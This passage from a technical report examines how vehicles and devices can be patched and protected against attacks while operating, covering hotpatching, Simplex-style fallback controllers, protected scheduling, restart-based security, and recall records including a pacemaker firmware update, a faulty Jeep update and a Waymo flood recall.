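C + F ≤ D

where C is the brake task's own worst-case execution time, F the longest time for which the flash is unavailable and D the deadline.

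| Flash operation | Flash unavailable | Time left for the brake task |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing flash | 5,920 µs | None |
| Adding a patch, FreeRTOS | 69 µs | 431 µs |
| Adding a patch, Zephyr | 44 µs | 456 µs |

An erasure lasts almost 12 times as long as the deadline. With Patchlings, which only adds data, the brake task never missed its deadline. The time was 69 µs with FreeRTOS and 44 µs with Zephyr, probably because of the clock speed, not the operating system. The processor ran at 48 MHz with FreeRTOS and at 80 MHz with Zephyr, so the two times correspond to about 3,300 and 3,500 clock cycles.

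A single erasure would add little to a car's stopping distance, since a car at 110 km/h travels 18 cm in 5.92 ms. But a brake controller may treat several missed deadlines in a row as a failure and shut down, and rewriting a whole program can take hundreds of erasures.

The test did not measure how a brake task behaves when it is patched itself, because the patch was for another task. The placeholders also add delay. On FreeRTOS, each one takes about 2.1 µs, even if the task has no patches. In a brake task that called 50 functions with placeholders in each run, they would add 105 µs, about a fifth of the task's deadline. Developers can reduce this delay by putting placeholders only in the functions most likely to need a fix, but then they cannot patch the others.

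Liu and colleagues also fixed seven known flaws in FreeRTOS and Zephyr. In one case the patched code took 6.01 µs, almost four times as long as the 1.55 µs it took with the official fix built in. They suggest that the patch used the cache inefficiently, but the ratio is so high mainly because the original code is so short. The patch added about 4.5 µs, and five of the other six added between 3.5 and 4.3 µs.

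All these results come from one type of evaluation board, and Liu and colleagues did not test Patchlings in a car. Patchlings has no safety certification. Liu and colleagues leave that to car makers and suppliers, because certification covers the whole system, including sensors, actuators and mechanical parts. Cars already on the road would first need an ordinary update to add the placeholders.

Developers cannot fully revoke a faulty patch. They can replace it with an empty one, but this does not restore any data the faulty patch has changed, and the old patch still takes up space in flash memory.

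Hotpatching also gives attackers a new target, because anyone able to install a patch could change the brake software while the car is moving. Patchlings relies on the ECU's existing protections, such as digital signatures, to keep out unauthorised patches. Each patch also complicates attestation, because it changes the correct contents of memory and the verifier then needs a record of which patches each car has. HERA leaves the flash unchanged, so a check of the flash alone would give the same result with or without a patch.

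### Installing a fix and proving it safe

Liu and colleagues say that ordinary updates often need months of re-validation, in which engineers show again that the changed system meets its safety requirements. Even a change to a minor task can affect other tasks, because they share memory, processor time and devices. Salehi and Pattabiraman cite a finding that devices receive a patch between about three months and more than a year after a vulnerability is discovered. That period includes work besides re-validation, such as adapting the fix to each device.

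If validation takes 90 days and installation takes an hour, instant installation would shorten the total by only 0.05%. The delay before installation also gives attackers time to use the flaw. Niesler and colleagues cite research in which working attacks became public on the same day as a patch or the day after.

Zhou and colleagues located the flaw, generated a patch and verified it within 10 minutes for more than 90% of their 102 repairs. But they verified only the patch, and a car maker has to show that the whole vehicle is still safe.

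Liu and colleagues argue that Patchlings shortens validation because it limits which tasks run a patch and how much time the patch can take. They did not measure the time saved, which would require validating the same fix with and without Patchlings. Their argument is plausible for tasks that do not run the patch, because those tasks run the same instructions as before and the time buffers keep the patch from taking processor time they need. Engineers could reasonably reuse much of the earlier evidence about those tasks.

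However, a patch may also affect other tasks by changing variables they read. For example, if a patch makes a speed-sensor task reject malformed messages, the brake task may have to use an old speed after a rejection, even though its own code is unchanged. Engineers still have to check every task that uses the speed.

A patch can also delay the results a task sends, even if the task finishes on time. The patch runs where the flaw is, while the empty loop runs at the end of the task, so any message the task sends between the two goes out later. A delay of 4 µs would rarely matter, but a longer patch could leave another ECU with out-of-date data.

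Patchlings would probably save the most time on a small fix that rejects oversized messages in a task with few connections to others. It would save much less on a change to the brake-pressure calculation, since engineers would have to retest the car's braking anyway. Car makers would also have to validate the placeholders and buffers in advance, because these are part of the original firmware.

### New weights for a neural network

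The published tests of these six systems used control programs, small operating systems and network libraries, not neural networks. The patches were tiny, between 16 and 172 bytes in the Patchlings tests. A driving network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can take up a gigabyte, and the network usually runs on a graphics processor.

Hotpatching could still correct the ordinary code around a network. A patch might limit the number of boxes that enter the duplicate filter or fix a flaw in the software that reads camera images. This code usually runs on larger computers than those in these tests. Hotpatching tools for Linux exist, but Zhou and colleagues consider them unsuitable for real-time systems because they use too many resources and cause interruptions.

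A car could in principle replace a network's weights while driving. Its computer would load the new weights into spare memory and then, between two camera images, change the address the network reads its weights from. Like storing two copies of the firmware, this would double the memory needed, so 1 GB of weights would take up 2 GB. Loading the new weights would also compete with the driving tasks for memory access.

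Validation is a bigger obstacle. A check on message length changes what a program does only when a message is too long, but a change to a network's weights has no such limit. In a simple layer of a network, each output is

y_i = Σ_j w_ij·x_j

where the x_j are the layer's inputs and the w_ij its weights. Changing one weight w_ij by an amount δ changes the output y_i by δ·x_j for every image in which x_j is not zero. Later layers can pass the change on to the final answer. Retraining a whole network usually changes most of its weights at once.

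New weights that correct one mistake can therefore cause others. Suppose the old network misses 200 pedestrians in a set of test images and the new one misses only 150. If both networks miss 100 of the same pedestrians, the new one misses 50 that the old one detected.

Engineers therefore cannot assume that earlier test results still apply once the weights change, so they have to start testing again. If a network makes no dangerous mistake in n independent test situations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million situations without a dangerous mistake. Engineers can replay recorded drives to the new network quickly, but the recorded traffic does not react if the new network would have driven differently.

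The limits Patchlings places on a patch would not help much here. Restricting new weights to the perception task does not contain their effects, because the planner bases its decisions on perception's output. A time buffer would not cover all the timing effects either. A network with the same structure does the same number of calculations as before, but it may report more objects and so slow down the tracker.

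Engineers could limit the change by keeping the old weights and adding a second network that takes over only under a stated condition, such as when the car is at certain junctions on the map. Otherwise the car would behave as before, and the earlier test results would still apply. But the condition has to be simple to check, because if another neural network decides when to switch, engineers have to validate its decisions in every situation the car may meet.

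## Prototypes that contain an attack without stopping the vehicle

A car may have to drive for months with an unpatched security flaw. If an attacker exploits the flaw on the road, the car must take control of the steering and brakes away from the compromised software while it keeps moving. Researchers have built several kinds of prototype to do this, mostly for drones, small robots and laboratory equipment.

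### The time available for recovery

Containing an attack takes three steps, which together must fit into the fault-tolerant time interval:

t_detect + t_switch + t_regain < FTTI

Here t_detect is the time from the start of the attack until the vehicle detects it, t_switch is the time it takes to hand control to software that still works, and t_regain is the time that software takes to bring the vehicle back to a safe course. FTTI is the fault-tolerant time interval.

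Detection can use up most of the time allowed for activating a fallback. The integrity check in the scheduling example runs every 100 ms and finishes within 95 ms of becoming ready. Malicious code that arrives just after the check has scanned its location can therefore stay undetected for up to 195 ms. BMW's limit of 200 ms for activating a fallback would then leave 5 ms for the switch.

The time to regain control depends on how the vehicle moves. Suppose compromised software steers a car out of its lane with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. If the car starts 0.85 m from the lane marking, it crosses the marking after about 0.65 seconds. A backup that steers back equally hard takes as long to cancel the sideways speed as the attacker took to build it up, so by the inequality it must take over within about 0.33 seconds. (This is cautious. Steering back slows the drift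 immediately, so the car would just stay in its lane if the backup took over after 0.46 seconds.)

Inertia gives other systems more time. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposes bounded-time recovery, a general method that relies on this inertia. After a fault, the system may produce wrong outputs for at most R seconds and must then work correctly again. The paper's example is an aircraft, which already copes with turbulence, so a short burst of wrong commands need not push it out of the range in which it flies safely. *GeoShield* (Cai and Phan, 2025) cites tolerable outages of 500 ms for building control and 2 seconds for the mechanism that disconnects customers when a power grid's frequency drops.

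An attacker who controls several computers can trigger faults in them one after another, each starting a new recovery period. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest limiting each recovery to R = D/f, where D is the time after which damage can occur and f is the largest number of computers an attacker might control. If D is 0.33 seconds and f is 3, each recovery must finish within 0.11 seconds.

Chen and colleagues only sketched the method. Gandhi, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems*, implemented a version for computers that crash. Each computer regularly sends its neighbours a list of counters, one for every computer in the network, and a counter that stops rising reveals a failure. Detection takes at most

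(K + 1)·P

where P is the time between messages and K a whole number greater than the number of links between the two most distant computers. With K = 5 and a message every 10 ms, the limit is 60 ms.

The remaining computers then switch to a schedule that engineers prepared for that failure, because there is no time to calculate one during the emergency. The number of schedules grows quickly, since a network of 30 computers has 466 possible cases with up to two failures and 4,526 with up to three. Gandhi and colleagues' planning algorithm cut the calculation time from hours to seconds.

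*REBOUND* extended the method to attacks in 2021. In a simulation of a slightly modified Volvo XC90 network, an attack made cruise control set to 65 mph malfunction for only tens of milliseconds, according to the project page *BTR for CPS*. Cruise control is an easy test, because even 50 ms of hard braking changes a car's speed by only about 1.4 km/h.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

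The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, keeps a simple controller ready to replace a complex one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the systems were running. More recent versions use a neural network as the high-performance controller.

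*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller can be simple enough to verify because it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It therefore does not need to drive as well as the network.

In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the safe controller could still rescue the vehicle if the complex controller gave the worst possible commands until the switch took effect. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the gap must be at least

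v·t + ½·c·t² + (v + c·t)²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the longest time before the safe controller has the brakes, c the strongest acceleration that compromised software could command and a the braking deceleration. The first two terms give the distance travelled before braking starts, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed. At 50 km/h, with c = 3 and a = 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 15 m if t is 150 ms and 33 m if t is 1 second. Immediate braking would take 12 m.

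The monitor needs only the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. It does not have to recognise the attack, so it also works against unknown malware and ordinary programming errors.

In traffic, however, a compromised controller can also swerve, and other vehicles move. Reachability analysis calculates all the states the vehicle could reach, but must finish within the monitor's own time budget. A rougher calculation is faster but needs a wider safety margin, which makes the monitor switch more often. If the margin is too narrow, it switches too late. On ice, decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car in the example would need about 54 m to stop, so a monitor set for a dry road would wait far too long.

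The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If this comes from a neural network that has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will not switch to the safe controller, which would not brake either if it used the same data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception for this reason, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail in the same way. For example, a simple program could use lidar to detect any solid object ahead, without identifying it. But an attacker who can falsify the lidar data before it reaches the neural network and the simple program could still cause errors in both.

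The monitor can return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. This works after a temporary error, but after an attack it returns control to software that is still compromised and may immediately drive towards the safety limit again. Keeping the safe controller in charge avoids this but limits what the vehicle can do.

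Even a monitor that works perfectly may not prevent all harm. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Simplex-style systems for driving focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. The paper adds checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. Without these checks, an intruder could send an electric car on safe detours until its battery was nearly empty.

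### Computing time that an intruder cannot take away

If the safe controller shares a processor with the complex controller, an intruder who controls the operating system can stop the safe controller from running by giving it no processor time.

TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors, separates a protected part of the system from the ordinary operating system. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) observe in *RT-TEE* that engineers usually use such protection only for confidentiality and integrity. An intruder then cannot read or change the protected program but may be able to prevent it from running on time.

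RT-TEE adds a guarantee of availability. According to *Demo* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), it requires hardware isolation for memory and devices, a secure timer, and a clock that software cannot change. When the timer runs out, the processor leaves the ordinary operating system, even if that system is compromised, and enters the protected part. A small scheduler there ensures that critical tasks get their share of processor time. The ordinary operating system keeps its own, more complicated scheduler, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

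The protected controller also needs access to its sensors and motors, so one monitor checks which device addresses and settings each request would use, and another limits how long untrusted tasks can occupy a device. Wang and colleagues recorded the messages that the drivers normally send to the devices, and the protected part replays them when needed. This avoids moving complete drivers into the protected part, which would add a lot of code that could contain flaws. Replaying messages works because real-time systems use their devices in predictable ways.

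In the 2023 demonstration, an attacker who already controlled the ordinary operating system halved the processor's clock speed. If such an attack doubled all execution times in the scheduling example, the driving tasks would need 170 ms of processor time every 100 ms. In the simulator, the drone's path deviated by more than 3 m, enough to hit machinery in the hall. With RT-TEE, a monitor rejected the change of clock speed while critical tasks were running, and the deviation stayed small. The simulator used data from a recorded flight, so the deviation was probably in the drone's estimate of its position and the crash was inferred. Wang and colleagues also tested RT-TEE on a real quadcopter for the 2022 paper.

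Cheap drones have strict deadlines and limited hardware for protecting memory, and they often lack the security hardware they need. *FC-TEE* (2025) presents a design for them that isolates small areas of memory and schedules tasks at several levels.

*Ringmaster* (2026) addresses the case where a protected controller still has to use the ordinary operating system to log data or communicate with remote operators. If the controller waited for each reply, a compromised operating system could delay it by not answering.

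Protected computing time suits a small backup controller better than a driving network. The protected part is meant to stay small, and the network may need a gigabyte of weights, a graphics processor and a large software driver. RT-TEE guarantees only that the controller runs, not that its commands are right. An attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in the protected program itself.

### Restarting before an intruder can do damage

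Restarting a computer from a clean copy of its software removes malicious code even if nobody has detected it. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a controller designed to restart so often that an intruder has no time to cause physical damage.

A separate hardware timer triggers each restart. The computer then loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its outside connections closed. While it is isolated, a safety controller stabilises the machine and another program calculates how long the next restart can safely be delayed. The program sends this time to the timer, which accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder cannot postpone the next restart. The computer then opens its connections and starts the normal controller. If the machine is too close to danger for any delay to be safe, the computer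 stays isolated until the safety controller moves the machine further away.

The calculation assumes that an attacker takes full control as soon as the connections open. It must show that the machine cannot reach an unsafe state before the next restart is complete, and that the safety controller can then return the machine, without an accident, to a state where the controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The waiting time replaces the detection time in the recovery inequality, so the design needs no attack detector.

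Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a laboratory helicopter with two motors and in a simulation of a warehouse's heating and cooling.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe wait before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Time to restart | 0.39 seconds, measured | 10 seconds, assumed |
| Share of time the normal controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

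The helicopter stayed stable during the attacks, but its normal controller was unavailable for more than a third of the time. During each restart, the motors kept following the last command they had received. A car that did the same at 110 km/h would travel 12 m in 0.39 seconds and 306 m in 10 seconds. Restarts are therefore more practical for a small controller than for a car's main driving computer, which would need a second computer to drive during the restart.

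Some designs restart on a timer, while others restart only after a crash. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares them by how long the system can remain compromised. A timer limits this to the time between restarts, but a design that waits for a crash has no such limit if the intruder avoids causing one.

A restart leaves the flaw in place, and Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that restarting alone may make it easier for the attacker to get back in. For machines that become unsafe too quickly for the strict calculation, they propose restarts at fixed intervals, which only reduce the probability of damage. If the chance of damage in one interval is p, the chance of damage within k intervals is

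1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding in each interval, the chance of at least one success reaches 63% after 100 intervals. Restarting at fixed intervals helps most if attacks usually need longer than one interval to succeed. Even the strict calculation relies on correct sensor readings, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who jams the sensors.

Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to prevent repeated break-ins by disabling the feature that the attacker had used. Their system, Gecko, divides a program into compartments. After an attack, it finds the input that caused it, restores the affected data from a saved copy and replaces the compartment with a fail-safe version that lacks the exploited feature. For example, a drone might lose the ability to receive new routes by radio but keep flying.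 Hotpatching could later repair the feature.

During recovery, Gecko met 83.3% of task deadlines, so the machine has to tolerate about one late result in six. Gecko also added 8.28% to running time, which would leave too little time for the 10 ms integrity check in the scheduling example.

### Replacing a suspect channel

A vehicle with several computing channels can disconnect a compromised one and continue with the others. Esteves-Veríssimo (2024), in *Safe and Secure AI/ML-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes a design that uses the kind of voting Völp and colleagues suggested, with the copies of each critical application on differently built ECUs. Four copies might require four times as many ECUs, so Esteves-Veríssimo suggests placing the copies on similar ECUs within the vehicle's existing network.

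Bounded-time recovery needs only two copies of each task to handle one compromised computer. If the copies disagree, other computers repeat the calculation and exclude the computer that gave the wrong result. In Cai and Phan's design, each group still needs at least three computers, but the third can do other work most of the time. Running only two copies relies on the vehicle's inertia to limit the effect of a wrong command, which may reach the motors before the other computers have checked it.

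Repeating a calculation settles the dispute only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, which Cai and Phan assume. Differently built neural networks often place the same pedestrian in slightly different positions even when they work properly, so engineers have to allow some disagreement. If the limit is 0.5 m, an attacker may be able to shift the pedestrian's detected position by 0.4 m without raising an alarm, but a much stricter limit would cause false alarms. Identical networks are easier to compare, but they share the same flaws.

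Voting also cannot correct false data that all the channels receive. If every channel uses images from one compromised camera, they may all produce the same wrong answer. Separate sensors, which BMW's two-channel design already has, reduce this risk but add to the vehicle's cost.

### False alarms

Any design that relies on detection must also cope with false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes ten decisions a second in a car that drives ten hours a day, for a total of 360,000 decisions a day. If one decision in a million is a false alarm and every alarm stops the car, the car makes an average of 0.36 unnecessary stops a day, and a fleet of 4,000 cars makes 1,440. Limiting the fleet to one unnecessary stop a day would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.4 billion decisions.

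Requiring three alarms in a row would filter out brief errors, but at ten decisions a second it would add 200 ms, which alone equals BMW's limit for activating a fallback. It would also prevent fewer false alarms than multiplying their individual probabilities suggests, because whatever caused one false alarm, such as an unusual sensor reading, may still be present a tenth of a second later.

Real attacks are probably much rarer than false alarms. If the fleet experiences one attack a year and the monitor detects it, there are about 526,000 false alarms for each real one. A response is worthwhile only if

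p·H > (1 − p)·C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that the response would prevent and C the harm it causes if the alarm is false. In this fleet, stopping at every alarm makes sense only if an attack would do more than 526,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, which can strand passengers or block traffic.

Engineers therefore often combine detection with logging or reduced function instead of stopping the vehicle. Logging adds little overhead, and staff can examine the records later. It also lets engineers measure the false-alarm rate before they allow the monitor to control anything. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1.4 billion, they would need about 4.3 billion independent decisions without a false alarm, or three days of driving by the whole fleet. It would take longer in practice because successive decisions about the same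 scene are not independent.

Logging alone cannot contain an intruder who already controls the brakes. In a reduced-function response, the car might disconnect its entertainment system, ignore data from other cars or slow down. Slowing from 110 to 80 km/h cuts the braking distance from 58 to 31 m and gives the monitor time to collect more evidence. If the alarm proves false, the car can speed up again.

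Attackers can also trigger false alarms. Cai and Phan consider railways and power grids in which each region switches to a restricted safe mode if messages from another region fail to arrive. A compromised computer could force this switch by holding messages back. Their system compares messages sent between the same regions at almost the same time. If one arrives much later than another, the delay was probably deliberate. If a computer is linked to too many suspicious delays, the system temporarily excludes it from communication between regions, which limits how often it can force the safe mode.

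### Automated incident response

Car makers can send security alarms to a vehicle security operations centre, where specialists investigate them. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) considers this too slow for an attack on a moving vehicle. Resolving an incident can take days or weeks, a large fleet produces a lot of data, and the vehicle may have no connection, possibly because of the attack. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, covers incident response, but as a process for developing remedies and updates.

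Hamad and Steinhorst argue that each vehicle should also be able to respond to attacks by itself and then share some of the information with the centre. They distinguish an automated response, which engineers program in advance for a given attack, from an autonomous response, which the vehicle's software works out at the time. An automated response is easier to test. For example, with ten types of alarm, five driving situations and three states of the backup, engineers have 150 combinations to check. An autonomous response might handle an attack that nobody foresaw, but engineers cannot list all its possible actions in advance.

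The right response also depends on what the vehicle is doing. Hamad and Steinhorst give the example of a compromised GPS receiver, which poses a much smaller risk in a car park than on a motorway. A parked car could refuse to start, while a car on the motorway could slow down and rely on its other sensors. Most current risk assessments take place during design and often ignore such differences. Hamad and Steinhorst want vehicles to reassess the risk as they drive, but they present this as a research goal and give no false-alarm rates. They also note that realistic attack data are scarce, which makes detectors hard to train and test.

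### Tests on moving vehicles

None of the tests of RT-TEE, Gecko or the restart design used a full-size car. The test platforms included the helicopter, the quadcopter and, for Gecko, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm. BMW tested its two-channel system on roads, but its published safety analysis deals with component failures, not attackers.

In *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, Tsai and Hariri tested a detector and a backup on a one-tenth-scale model car and in a simulator. The attack changed the perception software's settings so that the car no longer recognised stop signs. To detect such changes, a program regularly calculated digital fingerprints of the neural network's weights, settings and scripts. If a fingerprint did not match the stored one, the car switched to a verified backup of the software. In one test, the unprotected car drove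 past the stop signs after the attack, while the protected car stopped at them.

Tsai and Hariri report that the defence raised the mission success rate from 0% to over 90%. However, they ran each attack condition only five times, and even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of 55%. The defence was also less reliable at higher speeds. At 1.75 metres per second, only one test produced the correct response to a pedestrian.

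They treat that speed as equivalent to 17.5 metres per second, or 63 km/h, in a full-size car. On this scale, a model that brakes at 3 metres per second squared represents a car that brakes at 30, almost four times as hard as a real car on a dry road. The tests therefore support the claim that the software can detect the change and switch to the backup more strongly than the claim that a full-size car would stop in time.

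## The record of software updates in vehicles and devices in use

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's notice that its vehicles have a safety defect or do not meet a safety standard, together with a free remedy. The remedy may be an over-the-air update, so a recalled car may not need to go back to a dealer. Manufacturers report each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's records are the best public evidence of how updates work outside the laboratory, although they cover all kinds of defects, not only security flaws.

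### How many recalls involve software

Manufacturers recalled 29.3 million vehicles in 891 campaigns in 2025, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). NHTSA does not list software recalls separately in that report, so analysts make their own counts.

Liu and colleagues, who built Patchlings, state that software problems accounted for 46% of all US vehicle recalls in 2024, up from 14.2% in 2023, and affected 13.4 million vehicles. They took the figures from SDV Insider, an industry newsletter. NHTSA recorded 29.4 million recalled vehicles in 2024, and 13.4 million is 45.6% of that, so the 46% is almost certainly a share of vehicles and not of recall campaigns. The two shares differ greatly because a few campaigns cover millions of cars; three Tesla recalls in 2024 covered 4.7 million vehicles in total.

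The reported jump from 14.2% may therefore be misleading too. Warren (2024), in *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution*, reported that software accounted for nearly 15% of recall campaigns in 2023. If the newsletter's 14.2% is also a share of campaigns, it is being compared with a share of vehicles.

Warren counts a recall as software-related if the word "software" appears in the description of the defect or the remedy. He continues the count in AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. The analytics firm Recall Masters counted defects in software and electronics for 2025 and found about half as many, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*. The table compares the counts with NHTSA's totals for vehicle recalls.

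| Count | Campaigns | Share of campaigns | Vehicles | Share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, 2024 | 167 | 18% | 14.9 million | 51% |
| Warren, 2025 | 232 | 26% | 17.9 million | 61% |
| Recall Masters, 2025 | 119 | 13% | 8.2 million | 28% |

Both 13% and 61% are therefore accurate figures for the software share in 2025. Warren points out that software is often used to fix a problem it didn't cause. Toyota's 2009 recall followed cases of sudden acceleration that investigators traced to floor mats, and Toyota added software that checked whether the driver was pressing both pedals. One of the largest recalls on Warren's 2025 list concerns cracked fuel injectors in 694,271 Fords.

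Few of these recalls seem to have much to do with attackers. The most common fault on the 2025 list, a rear-view camera that shows no picture, accounts for 45 recalls.

### How many vehicles receive the fix

NHTSA reports that owners had the repair done on an average of 73.4% of the vehicles in each 2024 recall, leaving about a quarter unrepaired. The average was 67.0% for 2023 recalls and 61.5% for 2021 recalls. These figures cover recalls of every kind that had at least five quarters of reporting, plus any that reached 100% completion sooner.

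AutoSoftToday gave a completion rate of 59.8% for software recalls alone in 2024. That figure dates from partway through 2025, when some of the recalls were only months old, so it doesn't show that owners neglect software fixes more than other fixes.

Over-the-air updates should raise recall completion rates because they save the owner a trip. In 2025, they provided all or part of the remedy for 4.4 million recalled vehicles, or 15% of the total, down from 6.8 million (23%) in 2024. NHTSA does not give a separate completion rate for these updates.

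A high completion rate may be little evidence that the fix works. Volvo recalled 413,151 cars in May 2025 for a camera fault, and 92.56% of them had received the software update by December. Volvo then replaced the recall with another, which reset the completion rate to zero. NHTSA's over-the-air total for Volvo that year is 837,771, slightly more than twice 413,151, so it apparently counts most of these cars twice.

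Owners also have to wait for a remedy to exist. Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy within 60 days for 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

### A pacemaker updated while it paces

A pacemaker, unlike most recalled vehicles, has to keep working while its software is updated. In August 2017, Abbott released new firmware to fix security flaws in 465,000 implanted pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which it had bought. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that an attacker could have used the flaws to change the pacing commands or drain the battery. The new firmware requires other devices to prove their identity before communicating with the pacemaker, limits the commands the pacemaker accepts by radio, and stops it from sending unencrypted data.

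The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute. This fail-degraded mode works because that rate is enough for a person sitting in a clinic, though it might not be enough for someone climbing stairs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced the update in *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017). The notice also gave failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier firmware updates. The third column applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

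| Outcome | Rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Device returns to the old firmware after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 749 |
| Device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

HIPAA Journal reports that patients had to visit a clinic instead of receiving the update at home because of the risk of malfunction. According to Fornell (2017), doctors were to save the patient's settings beforehand, check afterwards that the device had left backup mode, and, for patients who depend on pacing, consider updating the device at a facility with temporary pacing equipment at hand.

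A rate of 0.003% is about one device in 33,000. If a failed update and a successful attack did equal harm, updating would reduce a patient's risk only if the chance of such an attack over the rest of the device's life were higher than that. Updating in a clinic strengthens the case for it, because staff can immediately treat a patient whose pacemaker fails. Nobody could estimate the chance of an attack, because the FDA knew of no patient whom one had harmed.

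Preparing the update carefully also took time. The short-selling firm Muddy Waters published the flaws in 2016, so attackers could have known about them for about a year before patients could get the firmware.

### An update that cut a Jeep's power

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent out an update to the infotainment system of its 4xe plug-in hybrids, which owners installed by accepting a pop-up message. Bell (2025) reports in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that over the weekend some cars suddenly lost power while driving and others stranded their owners. One owner told The Drive that she could not leave her immediate neighbourhood without the car losing power.

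The manufacturer, FCA US, explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which covers 24,238 Wranglers. After the update, communication between the telematics module (the car's radio link to the manufacturer) and the hybrid control processor could be incomplete. The processor might then reset while the car was moving, cutting drive power without warning.

By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US had 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports, but as of 15 October it knew of no accidents or injuries. Losing propulsion may be tolerable as a rare fault in a single car, as in BMW's two-channel design, but it is harder to accept when one update can cause it in thousands of cars on the same weekend.

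Jeep cancelled the update and, on Saturday evening, sent out another that restored the previous version. The second update installed automatically, without the owner's approval, but the car had to be switched on in a place with good mobile coverage, ideally for at least 10 minutes. A car in an underground garage would therefore have kept the faulty software.

The rollback was quick because the old version already existed and had a record of working. A corrected version took far longer. FCA US told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that the remedy was not yet available. NHTSA still listed the recall as without a remedy in February 2026, four months after the faulty update.

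The fault also started in the telematics system, which does not drive the car. Limiting a patch to one task, as Patchlings does, would not have been enough here, because the problem was in the messages between two computers. Engineers would have had to test the new telematics software together with the hybrid controller, ideally in a moving car.

### Waymo's restrictions after a flood

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had a different choice because it operates its own cars. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded road in San Antonio. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on, and that the flood washed it into Salado Creek.

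Waymo began to restrict its fleet the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions in which they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It also paused service in San Antonio, WDBO reported. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the filing date as 30 April. The final fix was still in development in mid-May. Waymo planned to send it over the air, with no visits to a service centre, according to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026).

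A restriction of this kind is much easier to validate than new driving software. It rules out some roads and weather conditions without changing how the car drives elsewhere, so the earlier test results still apply. But it depends on accurate weather data, and an unforecast flash flood could still hit a car on a permitted road. A car already on an excluded road when the rain starts also has to leave it.

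In 2026, Waymo also suspended highway rides because of construction zones while it changed its software. Passengers lost the faster routes but could still travel on ordinary streets.

Once a fix is ready, a fleet operator can install it between trips and keep a car parked until it has the new software. If Waymo's fleet had reached only NHTSA's average completion rate of 73.4%, about 1,000 of the 3,791 cars would still be driving without the fix a year later. The table compares the three cases.

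| | Pacemaker | Jeep | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to install | Patient and doctor | Owner | Operator |
| What must keep working meanwhile | Pacing | Nothing, if the car is parked | Nothing, if the car is parked |
| Protection before the final fix | None comparable | Return to the old version | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| If the update goes wrong | Staff provide temporary pacing | The owner may find out in traffic | The operator can withdraw the fleet |

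A maker of private cars could in principle impose similar limits, for example by disabling a motorway assistant in heavy rain. But it cannot tell owners to stay at home, and an owner may have no other way to travel.

### What the rules require

Two United Nations regulations cover cybersecurity and software updates in road vehicles. Both have been in force since January 2021, and the European Union has applied them to all new cars since July 2024. The United States has not adopted them. NHTSA publishes non-binding guidance on vehicle cybersecurity and relies on its power to order recalls.

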